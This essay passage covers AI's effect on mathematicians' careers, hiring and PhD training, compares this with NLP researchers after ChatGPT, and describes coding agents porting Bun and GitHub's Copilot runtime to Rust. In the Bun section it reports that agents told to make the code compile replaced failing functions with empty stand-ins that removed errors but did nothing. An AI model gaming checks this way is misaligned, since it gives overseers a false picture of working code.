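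The timing suggests that AI explains much of the recent change in mathematics, because the MIT question covers the months after mid-July 2026 and the funding changes had begun more than a year earlier. But AI and funding overlap as causes. DeepTech reports that nearly 70 per cent of the MIT respondents worry that money for basic mathematics is moving to private AI laboratories. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoc for $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI use for a professor. This comparison is unfair to postdocs, since many also teach, but an administrator under pressure to cut costs might still make it.

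Most people with science PhDs have long left academia. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the usual figures for science and engineering: 53 per cent leave on finishing the PhD, another 17 per cent leave after some years of research, and 30 per cent get a permanent post. An estimate for mathematicians, based on a database of who supervised whom, is fairly close. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) concluded that the path from a postdoc to a research career "appears to leak". It suggested that the number of postdocs had grown since the 2008 downturn while doctoral departments offered fewer tenure-track jobs.

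Any effect of AI would be hard to detect at first. Suppose it raised the share of graduates who leave straight after the PhD from 53 to 60 per cent. A department with ten graduates a year would lose less than one extra person a year, which it could not distinguish from chance. Figures for hiring, PhD admissions and departures in mathematics in 2026 do not appear to be public yet. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that a fall in graduate enrolment may be five to seven years away, because academia reacts slowly. Applications should fall sooner than enrolment, since a department with more applicants than places can fill its programme even when interest drops.

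Better surveys may help in the meantime. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asks mathematicians for written answers, including about their economic circumstances, and publishes them. He says it isn't a rigorous survey, and one reader replied that the community needed real statistics, broken down by career stage. In November a multiple-choice poll opened to anyone who had published in a mathematics journal in the past five years. As theHigherGeometer pointed out, that rule excludes people who have finished a PhD but whose first paper is still with a journal.

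### Hiring by talks and oral examination

Committees used to infer ability from publications. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, draws on his work on several editorial boards, where he sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics in a paper, however much of it AI contributed. He agrees, but this means that a publication no longer indicates what its author can do. Baker asks whether hiring, tenure or prize committees will have to assess that instead.

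Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that hiring committees spend more time talking to candidates and rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and less on papers alone. They want the profession to move from an "ownership culture", in which people compete for priority, to one that values understanding and judgement. A conversation can show whether a candidate understands a proof, which a paper no longer can. A candidate who understands it can usually say which step was hard, what would go wrong without a certain assumption, and why a more obvious approach fails.

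This would mainly take up the time of senior members of departments. If 300 people apply for a postdoc and three mathematicians each talk to every applicant for an hour, the interviews take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Most departments would therefore interview only a shortlist, probably drawn up from papers and letters. Oral examination would then help to choose among the finalists, but the problem would remain for everyone else. Departments could spend less time per applicant by sharing the examinations, as journals share referees, but a poor performance on one day would then hurt a candidate's chances at all of them.

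Candidates could game the assessment by rehearsing. Students in wealthy departments would get more practice, and someone with a good memory could recite an AI model's explanation. In a video interview, a candidate could have a model open on another screen. Committees could also use vague criteria to hire people they already know. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) warns that qualities such as "taste" are easier to manipulate than a count of theorems, and that famous mathematicians could end up deciding who has it. He recommends several kinds of evidence and several independent judges, which would reduce this risk but cost more.

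### Credit for explanations

Sanderson proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has earned in the past. He uses the term for any work that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?", even if only specialists can follow it.

In a proof, definitions come first, but a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after the reader has seen the problem that it solves. For example, a textbook might define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and readers may wonder why 1 is excluded. A motivated explanation could start by breaking numbers into factors, as in 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, and point out that it would be useful if each number had only one such breakdown. The reader can then see why 1 is left out. If it were a prime, 12 would also be 1 × 2 ×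 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on without end. Sanderson particularly likes accounts that begin with a simple but wrong idea and repair it step by step, which the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls "discovery fiction".

The proposal would give universities and prize committees a reason to reward work that now earns little credit. Sanderson's example is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject that Gowers edited. Gowers has said that he probably wouldn't have got the job without his Fields Medal, and that it took about half his working time for some five years. An early-career mathematician could hardly have risked spending that much time on it.

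Other candidates would lose the most, because a department that hires a good explainer has one fewer job for someone who proves theorems. Journals are already short of referees, and they would also have to find specialists to review explanations. Sanderson admits that his standard is less clear-cut than proof, and writes, "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He thinks one can still check whether it's clear where each new idea came from. That would help an honest reviewer, but a language model can write a plausible story about how someone might have discovered a theorem, and reviewers would struggle to tell whether an applicant had thought of that story. An explanation may therefore be a better measure of what readers gain than of who deserves a job. Sanderson also discloses an obvious bias, since he makes his living explaining mathematics, although his funding comes from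 outside universities.

### What a PhD thesis should show

A thesis used to be decent evidence that its author had learned to do research. Koberda argues that graduate programmes now need to check this directly. He suggests that students should still prove something new, but also describe where the problem and the ideas came from, including failed approaches, and explain what other mathematicians should learn from the result. They would also disclose which tasks they gave to a machine and how they checked its output.

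The defence, the oral examination at the end of a PhD, would carry more weight than it usually does. Examiners might ask the student to change an assumption and say what breaks. For example, if the thesis proves a theorem about prime numbers, an examiner might ask what goes wrong for 6. A student who understands the proof should be able to point to the step where a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. This fails for 6, which divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9.

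Koberda divides training into two modes. In independent mode, students work without AI because doing the work is how they acquire the skill. In augmented mode, they may use it as aggressively as they like. The boundary depends on the student. A beginner loses nothing by asking a model to format a bibliography, but one who has it prove lemmas may never learn to judge them. Koberda says that the distinction is not a moral one and that AI doesn't contaminate mathematics. He cites a similar proposal by David Glickenstein, who would normally keep timed qualifying examinations free of AI and set other tasks in which students check and correct a machine's work.

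These rules would take examiners some time, but they would burden students more. Someone who spends two years mainly in independent mode will probably finish with fewer papers than a rival who doesn't, so the rules would hurt careful students unless hiring committees also stopped counting papers. Universities might have to fund students for longer. Disclosure depends on students' honesty, because a finished thesis doesn't show who had the ideas. Oral examinations are harder to fake, but Koberda notes that language, disability, personality and nerves can affect how a student performs, so he treats the defence as one piece of evidence among several.

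### Mathematicians who refuse AI

Some mathematicians want nothing to do with AI, for reasons ranging from the conduct of AI companies to the fear that AI will ruin what they love about the subject. Tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, expects companies and social-media users to flood mathematics with hastily generated work that others will have to clean up, and worries that early-career mathematicians will leave in large numbers within five years.

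The most far-reaching proposal on behalf of early-career mathematicians comes from Weinreich, who calls for total opposition to "artificial mathematics". As Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, summarises it in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), departments would ban AI in student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and value AI-free papers more highly in tenure decisions. Reserved posts would solve a real problem, since people who refuse AI will find it hard to match the output of those who use it. But unless universities added money, these posts would come out of the same small supply of jobs.

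Barak asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that other people found with AI. This soon became a practical question for number theorists, and those who avoid AI must now decide whether they may use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem. Refusing would cut them off from much of their subject, while accepting would make "AI-free" describe only the last stage of the work. The label is also nearly impossible to verify. A chess tournament can search its players and watch them for a few hours, but a mathematician works on a paper for months in private. The visitor who broke a promise to the research group was caught only because he or she sent in the proof.

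Voluntary arrangements may work better than reserved jobs. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two recent collaborations that produced important results, one that excluded AI on ethical grounds and one that relied on it. In the second, the mathematician behind the AI-assisted discovery invited people already working on the problem to write a joint paper. A similar invitation would have spared the research group in the MIT survey much of its anger, whatever its views on AI.

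Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, suggests that students keep studying the fundamentals, learn what AI can do in their own specialty, and practise explaining mathematics to each other. He does not tell them whether to use AI. He also urges them to compare pay and working conditions and to organise with students in other departments. This advice is unusual in a mathematics paper but sensible, because nearly every proposal for hiring and training costs money or staff time, and graduate students have little say over either unless they act together.

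### The money available so far

In mid-October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DeepTech, the money will support workshops, checks on AI-assisted results and work on professional norms, and grant recipients will get access to models. A commenter on Tao's blog objected that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs and would mostly help the companies get their output digested. In November OpenAI extended its free access scheme to as many as 200,000 researchers. The scheme would help students who now pay $200 a month, but it creates no jobs. On 13 November the German Mathematical Society's board called for new conditions for early-career researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation.

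### Whether mathematicians will still have a role

Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who went to work on AI safety at OpenAI, expects AI to surpass very soon what professional mathematicians now do. Koberda reports that Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he feared that a conventional project begun now might prepare them for a career that no longer exists in a recognisable form. His reasoning holds even if AI doesn't replace everybody, because a PhD lasts several years and an adviser who expects the job to disappear within that time shouldn't encourage a 22-year-old to train for it. But if every adviser stopped taking students, the profession would end even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

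Fernando Borretti is more pessimistic. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written the day after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, he tries to answer every reassurance he expects to hear, including that mathematicians will choose the problems and teach what AI discovers. He expects AI to have better taste in problems and to be the better teacher. He also doesn't think anybody will need to understand the results, because AI will use new mathematics to do new science and that science to do new engineering, and companies that insist on a human who understands it all will lose to companies that don't.

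Reassurances of this kind have held up poorly in 2026. In February, Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer's view that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. That was reasonable at the time, and the post agreed but warned that things could change quickly. The essay from Washington University similarly relies on "mathematical taste". Baker, who does not want mathematicians replaced, thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the best of them. Choosing a career on the assumption that AI lacks some particular ability is a large risk.

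Optimists often mention chess, since people kept playing it after computers became far stronger than any human. Borretti considers this the most interesting objection to his view. He answers that nobody has a reason to replace human chess players, because chess is self-contained and a stronger program doesn't help anyone design a drug, whereas a machine's advantage in mathematics matters to science and industry. Avigad, who is an optimist, also calls the chess comparison "small comfort", because schools don't require children to study chess from kindergarten to the end of high school and few people can make a living teaching it. He adds that art and music might be a better comparison, but that they too struggle for support. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) nevertheless gives a reason for encouragement, which is that podcasts that used to interview political commentators are now inviting mathematicians.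 The paper suggests that the profession could use this attention to adapt, and describes the alternative as departments full of old people reminiscing about "the good old days".

The best optimistic arguments, including Barak's, would hold even if AI became better than people at mathematics. Barak notes that Archimedes had a royal patron, Fermat was a lawyer, and states have paid people for pure research only since the seventeenth century. Mathematicians have changed their sources of funding and working habits before, and he thinks they can do so again. He also argues that people will be able to follow what AI finds. Human brains have hardly changed since prehistory, yet undergraduates routinely learn quantum mechanics, because each generation compresses earlier work into simpler concepts. AI could compress its own findings in the same way. Finally, he thinks it would be unwise to remove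 human curiosity from research, because nobody can predict which pure research will be useful and the consequences might take decades to appear.

Borretti replies to the argument about compression that the frontier may move so far that a person couldn't reach it in a lifetime, even in a narrow specialty. The evidence so far is mixed. Mathematicians turned some of the year's AI proofs into readable arguments within weeks, but the Riemann proof is still mostly code. These are a few famous theorems with many eager readers, and hundreds of lesser results may have too few. Compression also takes work, and Barak's history doesn't show who will do it or whether anybody will pay them.

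Avigad expects AI to prove theorems better than people can, and wants mathematicians to own the tools instead of testing them for companies. They would then use AI to do "the kind of mathematics we know and love, but better". He also thinks scientists and engineers need a way to ask AI precise questions and check its answers, and that mathematics provides one. If he is right, departments that teach this will keep enrolling the engineering and business students whose courses pay for many mathematics posts. This is a stronger argument for mathematics jobs than the love of chess, but it supports hiring teachers more than hiring people who prove theorems. Baker similarly expects universities to value good teaching and exposition more highly, and warns that research ability alone won't be enough.

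More than half of the MIT respondents said they would leave the field if research came to consist only of digesting and explaining AI proofs. Some of them called this future a comfortable idea for tenured professors and AI companies, and doubted that anyone would fund it for long. Respondents gave deep understanding and beauty as their main reasons for choosing mathematics, ahead of solving problems, but for those who would leave, understanding came from working through the mathematics themselves. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it safely, but if you have never climbed through the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. The question described an extreme case, though. An actual job would probably mix explanation with teaching and some research, so fewer people might leave than the answer implies.

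Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that universities will keep paying mathematicians. Endowments for mathematics generally can't be spent on anything else, educational institutions change slowly, and students still want human teachers. They add that people with mathematics PhDs have always found good jobs outside academia. These are good reasons to expect that today's professors will keep their posts, but they are less reassuring for mathematicians still looking for one, because a university can shrink a department by not replacing professors who retire.

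The two sides therefore have different amounts at stake. In October, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, called it paradoxical that people might not want to join a field during a scientific revolution. An anonymous PhD student replied that this missed the point of why they do mathematics. In *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), Lozano-Robledo accepts much of the criticism and says that people with secure jobs have a duty to protect those who could suffer. He still hopes that students who see the field heading for disaster will stay and help change its direction. Aougab writes that it might not matter if the career disappeared, provided that something like a universal basic income gave people time to think about mathematics. He fears a future in which even fewer people have that time than now.

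## Language-technology researchers after ChatGPT

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, went through a similar crisis almost four years before mathematicians did. A week after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people at one of the field's main conferences were asking each other whether that conference would be the last. The conference has continued, and the field now publishes far more papers than it did then, but many of the problems those researchers had been working on disappeared.

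### Separate systems for separate tasks

Until about 2020, NLP researchers built separate systems for separate language tasks, such as translation, summarising, question answering and parsing. Question answering usually meant finding the answer in a given passage. Parsing meant working out the grammar of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Each task had its own datasets and methods, and a system built for parsing couldn't translate.

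Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers about how the field had changed. The older ones remembered a small community where everybody knew each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for work without asking for specific results, and people judged a system by watching a demonstration. That changed after the release in 1993 of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that people had marked up with their grammar. Researchers could then run rival systems on the same sentences and compare scores. Tests of this kind, called benchmarks, spread to other tasks, and in the early 2000s DARPA began to demand results on them every year. One interviewee said the immediate goal of a typical paper was to add another 2 per cent to the score.

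Benchmarks gave NLP a weaker form of automatic checking than Lean gives mathematicians, because a benchmark shows only how often a system matches the expected answers. They also made it obvious when a new method had overtaken the old ones. Another interviewee said that labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on kept researchers busy for about 20 years, while newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months.

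### How sentiment classification lost its specialists

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, used to work on sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling. A shop might use it to sort customer reviews. The simplest program counts approving and disapproving words, so it fails on a sentence such as "The plot is thin and the acting is poor, but I loved it", which has two disapproving words and one approving one.

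In 2013 Potts and colleagues at Stanford tried to teach a program how the parts of a sentence combine. They split about 12,000 sentences from film reviews into more than 215,000 phrases and paid people to rate how positive each phrase was. A program trained on the ratings could learn, for example, that the words after "but" often outweigh the words before it. It classified about 85 per cent of test sentences correctly, up from about 80 per cent for earlier methods.

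In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns from a huge amount of text. Researchers adapted it to a task by training it a little further on labelled examples. BERT got about 95 per cent of the film sentences right, without special treatment of grammar.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020 and more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, often made even further training unnecessary. A user could type an instruction, add two or three reviews marked positive or negative, and paste in a new one for the model to label. The same model would also attempt a French translation if asked. A small specialised program might still be cheaper for a shop with millions of reviews, but there was little left for a research group to discover. In *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), an oral history with 19 current and former NLP researchers,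 Potts said that questions like this had once seemed central and were now peripheral.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, which he describes as a "career-existential crisis". Potts gave the model logic questions, intending to show his group that it had only memorised things, but had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick".

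The rest of the field kept going after GPT-3 came out. Researchers had to pay to use the model, and for a while many frowned on papers about a private product. ChatGPT was much harder to ignore. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy of Yale says ChatGPT ended entire types of research, whereas a rival's paper often ends a single project.

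Others doubt that anything was solved. Anna Rogers, who edits ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the field's main conferences, told Quanta that she wasn't concerned because she didn't think language was "done". When Gururaja and colleagues asked interviewees what it meant to "solve" a problem, most hedged and said that a dataset could be solved but a problem rarely could. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gives the example of developers in India who, after ChatGPT came out, planned to have models work in English and then translate the output. A maths exercise about dividing a key lime pie would then reach Indian pupils in Hindi, though most of them would not know what one is.

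ChatGPT could make a research project pointless without mastering language, because it could leave academics with nothing interesting to publish about the task. That distinction was little comfort to a student halfway through a thesis.

### Leaving, staying and joining the companies

Early-career researchers were hit hardest. Callison-Burch says it helps to have tenure when something like this happens, and some PhD students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a PhD student at Pennsylvania, says nobody he knew quit, but some dragged their feet or became cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas thought about dropping out because the most important work seemed to be happening in industry, and Mooney suspected the student might be right.

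Soon after ChatGPT's release, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fired part of its research team. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, learned that anyone who stayed would have to build large models or train them to follow instructions. Rajani did so, wrote what amounted to a recipe for an open version of ChatGPT, and used that success to raise money for a start-up. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, moved to Anthropic. Julian Michael, a PhD student when BERT came out, later headed a safety laboratory at the company Scale AI.

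*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) identified 5,403 researchers who had established themselves in NLP between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 4,181 published at least one NLP paper between 2021 and 2026, and the remaining 23 per cent or so published none. This figure is a poor guide to ChatGPT's effect because some people stopped before ChatGPT existed, others probably took company jobs in which they no longer publish, and anyone whose last paper came out in 2021 counts as having stayed.

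### Studying the models

Many of those who stayed began studying the models themselves. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. She says some readers reacted as if she had hurt their baby. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who also works for Google DeepMind, defends the new focus because she sees no way to understand language without explaining what language models do.

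Some researchers in the field criticize this work. Rogers gave up a plan for another benchmark because testing GPT-3 felt like "product testing for free". McCoy thinks researchers who test large language models (LLMs) without access to the training data have become "LLM-ologists". Outsiders can't tell whether a model did well on a question because it had already seen the answer. Partly for this reason, Beltagy's institute built OLMo, a model whose workings anyone can inspect, and released it in 2024.

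The special theme of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, was interpretation, the attempt to explain why a model gives the answers it does. Only 124 of the 12,148 submissions went to the theme track, according to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), though papers on interpretation could also go to the ordinary tracks.

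AI has also complicated the collection of new data. NLP researchers rely on paid online workers to write and label examples, as Potts's group did, but those workers can now have a model do it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about this and cautions that people who were already worried were more likely to reply.

### Whether the models understand language

The field's most bitter argument began before ChatGPT. In 2020 Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which and eventually answers in one person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other person faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks,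 it can't help because it has never connected the words with real bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only to imitate text cannot learn meaning. Julian Michael wrote a paper-length rebuttal. Bender's next paper, written with Timnit Gebru and others, warned of the dangers of ever larger models, and Bali recalls that the whole community split for and against it.

The octopus story implies that imitation will fail on a new practical problem. That prediction has held up poorly, since models have solved problems that nobody had solved before. But Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, so a supporter of their argument can accept every new theorem and still deny that the model understands it. Developers have also complicated the argument by training models on images as well as text.

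*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". This claim is weaker than the usual summary of the dispute, because a person could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. The 327 replies came from about 5 per cent of the researchers who qualified, and 58 per cent of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of ACL's members.

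The survey also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. Dugan told Quanta that when he read the survey at his first conference, before ChatGPT came out, he thought the believers in scaling sounded like "nutcases".

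In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (May 2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues reported that only 29 per cent of 303 researchers from NLP and neighbouring fields regarded current systems as intelligent. Just 16.2 per cent saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and those people were more likely to think that such systems already existed. Their answers predate the mathematical results of 2026.

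### Growth in papers, money and newcomers

The number of NLP papers grew enormously. Submissions to the ACL conference had already risen from 956 in 2010 to 3,429 in 2020, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). ACL's *Conference Acceptance Rates* shows that they then levelled off until 2022. The table gives later comparisons. Findings is a second tier of papers that ACL publishes outside the main conference programme.

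| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the ACL conference | 3,378 (2022) | 12,148 (2026) |
| Papers accepted there, including Findings | 1,062 (2022) | 4,459 (2026) |
| Papers a year at all ACL venues | about 975 (2015) | over 8,700 (2025) |
| Submissions in one round of ACL Rolling Review | 10,518 (January 2026) | 17,087 (May 2026) |
| Reviewers available for that round | 8,633 (January 2026) | 10,636 (May 2026) |

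The first row slightly overstates the growth, because authors never sent many of the 2026 papers to the conference for a final decision. They sent 6,564, which is still almost twice the 2022 total.

Submission counts also overstate the growth of the profession. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) attributes 38 per cent of the May submissions to authors with no available publication record, and mentions cases of outright spam. In June, the organisers' *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) had still described the surge as a "luxury problem" caused by too many good-faith papers. Since October, each submission has had to name a qualified person who will review or chair in return, or else enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers in a round, or more than five as first author.

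Jurgens found that established NLP researchers placed nearly 80 per cent of their papers at ACL venues until 2020 but 63 per cent in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from 4 to 31 per cent over the decade. More than half of that rise came from researchers sending papers on the same topics to different venues. Papers at the general conferences receive 75 to 118 per cent more citations than closely matched ACL papers, though Jurgens does not claim that the venue causes the difference. He helped run ACL's 2026 conference, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the move away from ACL.

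NLP may therefore have lost standing as a separate field even as its subject prospered. In *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023), members of an American NLP laboratory complained that one programme listed machine learning and large language models among the kinds of expertise it wanted, but not NLP. In Abbott's terms, the sponsors had stopped recognising the field's jurisdiction over computers and language.

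The evidence on jobs and funding is patchier, but it points to growth in industry. Google and Bloomberg are the top sponsors of this year's EMNLP, another of the main conferences. Other sponsors include Apple, Baidu and Tencent, and several logos on EMNLP 2026's *Sponsors* (2026) link to the company's careers page. Sponsorship shows that companies want to recruit these researchers, but not how many they hire. The money has also made researchers dependent on industry in a new way. Beltagy compares the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists need but no single university could build. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google finds scientific discussion confusing when some participants have a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion.

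### What differs from mathematics

NLP researchers helped to build the technology that displaced them, so many already had the skills it required. A specialist in summarising who had trained neural networks could learn to train larger ones, but specialists in grammar had less to offer. Pavlick remembers one of the transformer's inventors stressing, almost as a provocation, that the design behind all these models used no insights from language. One of Gururaja's interviewees described colleagues from linguistics departments who left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. McCoy says that "corners of grammar" would bring him the greatest joy, but his job has typecast him as an AI person.

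Mathematicians have fewer job options than NLP researchers had. AI companies do hire some of them, but knowing algebraic geometry doesn't help much in training a model. NLP researchers also gained a new subject that nobody had yet explained and that companies would pay them to study. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is understanding and explaining AI proofs, which many early-career mathematicians don't want as a job.

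The most important difference between NLP and mathematics is that ChatGPT in 2022 could do what NLP researchers' systems did, but not the research itself. People still had to think of the experiments, run them and write the papers. An AI model that proves a theorem does the mathematician's own work, so NLP's growth after 2022 is weak evidence that mathematics will recover in the same way.

NLP researchers may now face this second kind of displacement themselves. Reviewers for ACL's 2026 conference found many papers citing literature that did not exist, and the organisers removed more than 100 others for the same reason after accepting them. Language models easily invent references, but the organisers did not try to establish who had written these. One keynote was about using AI to manage AI conferences. According to its title, AI had caused the conferences' problems.

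## Software engineers and AI that writes the code

AI models now write programs and prove theorems, so software engineers, like mathematicians, are seeing AI do their work. Computers can check much of what engineers produce, as Lean can check a proof. Because millions of engineers work for thousands of companies, economists can measure AI's effects on output and jobs that would be hard to detect in a small academic field.

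### What a coding agent does

Early AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. An agent works through a request on its own. Suppose an online shop charges Norwegian customers the wrong delivery price, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The model inside the agent can only produce text, but a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the model's next input. The model requests a search for "delivery", gets back a list of files and opens two. It finds a price table that lists Norway under the wrong region, and edits the table.

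Then it runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the expected answers. One test fails because the new price has no currency. The model reads the error message, edits the code again and reruns the tests until they pass. It then submits the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can inspect before merging it into the main program.

People now intervene in this cycle only occasionally. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied a sample of 13 million sessions from June 2026 on Copilot, the AI assistant of GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Users typed few requests, and each one set off a long chain of steps. The sessions included 761 million calls to a model, or nearly 60 per session.

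### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a language named Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. In Zig, programmers must specify when the program releases each piece of memory. If they forget, memory slowly fills up, and if the program releases a piece too early, it can crash. Rust, another language, handles most of this automatically. Its compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks Rust's memory rules.

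*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, in 1,448 files, into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents started on the rest. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The two reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

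At the busiest point, about 64 copies were running at once and producing 1,300 lines of code a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed one section of the program at a time before working on the failing tests. When Bun's test servers first ran the whole suite, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, the number had fallen to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents undid each other's work because they shared the same files. Later, when told to get everything to compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but left the functions doing nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped doing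 this within a few hours.

The port cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Less than 1 per cent of the billed text was new output, because an agent repeatedly rereads its instructions, the code and its own earlier steps. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it.

Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so the port is also an advertisement, but outsiders can check the main claim. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that the new version already runs on a very large number of computers.

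### GitHub's 800,000 lines

GitHub's project was larger and more gradual. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the conversion of the software that runs the Copilot agent from TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) described the project in September in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took 128 pull requests and about 14 and a half weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the project took around $120,000 in model costs and about three weeks of his time. He thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

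GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls that true in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Nobody read all the new code. If the 128 pull requests contain all of it, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, or about 120 printed pages.

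Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex points out that new software has no such model to copy. Someone has to decide how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist, usually by trial and error. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss undocumented behavior in the old program.

### Tests compared with proofs

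Tests let a machine reject bad code without an expert's judgement, as Lean does for bad proofs. But a test covers only the case it was written for. Suppose a shop wants to take 10 per cent off every price, and one test checks that a $100 item now costs $90. A program that wrongly subtracts $10 from every price passes this test. A second test with a $200 item would catch the mistake, but only if someone thought to write it. A formal proof that the program always takes off 10 per cent would cover every price.

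Bun had an unusually thorough set of tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The Rust version passed them all on every type of computer that Bun supports, with no tests skipped or deleted. Sumner nevertheless lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit. In another, the Zig code had put a necessary step inside a safety check. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust drops that kind of check from the version that users install, so the step disappeared too.

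The Rust compiler is more like Lean than the tests are, because it guarantees that ordinary Rust code is free of certain memory errors whatever the input. It doesn't check whether the program does what its users want. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is outside the guarantee, in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the responsibility for preventing these errors, often because the code has to work with older libraries.

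Tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when an AI model writes both. Microsoft's team for .NET, a widely used system for building and running programs, began trying Copilot's coding agent on its own code in May 2025. After ten months, according to a summary on daily.dev, tests made up 65.7 per cent of the lines the agent had added, and the team warned that such tests may encode wrong behaviour. If a model misunderstands how a discount should work, it can write a faulty program and a test that the program passes. Lean has a similar weakness, since a person must still read the formal statement, but one statement is much quicker to read than thousands of tests.

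### METR's trials

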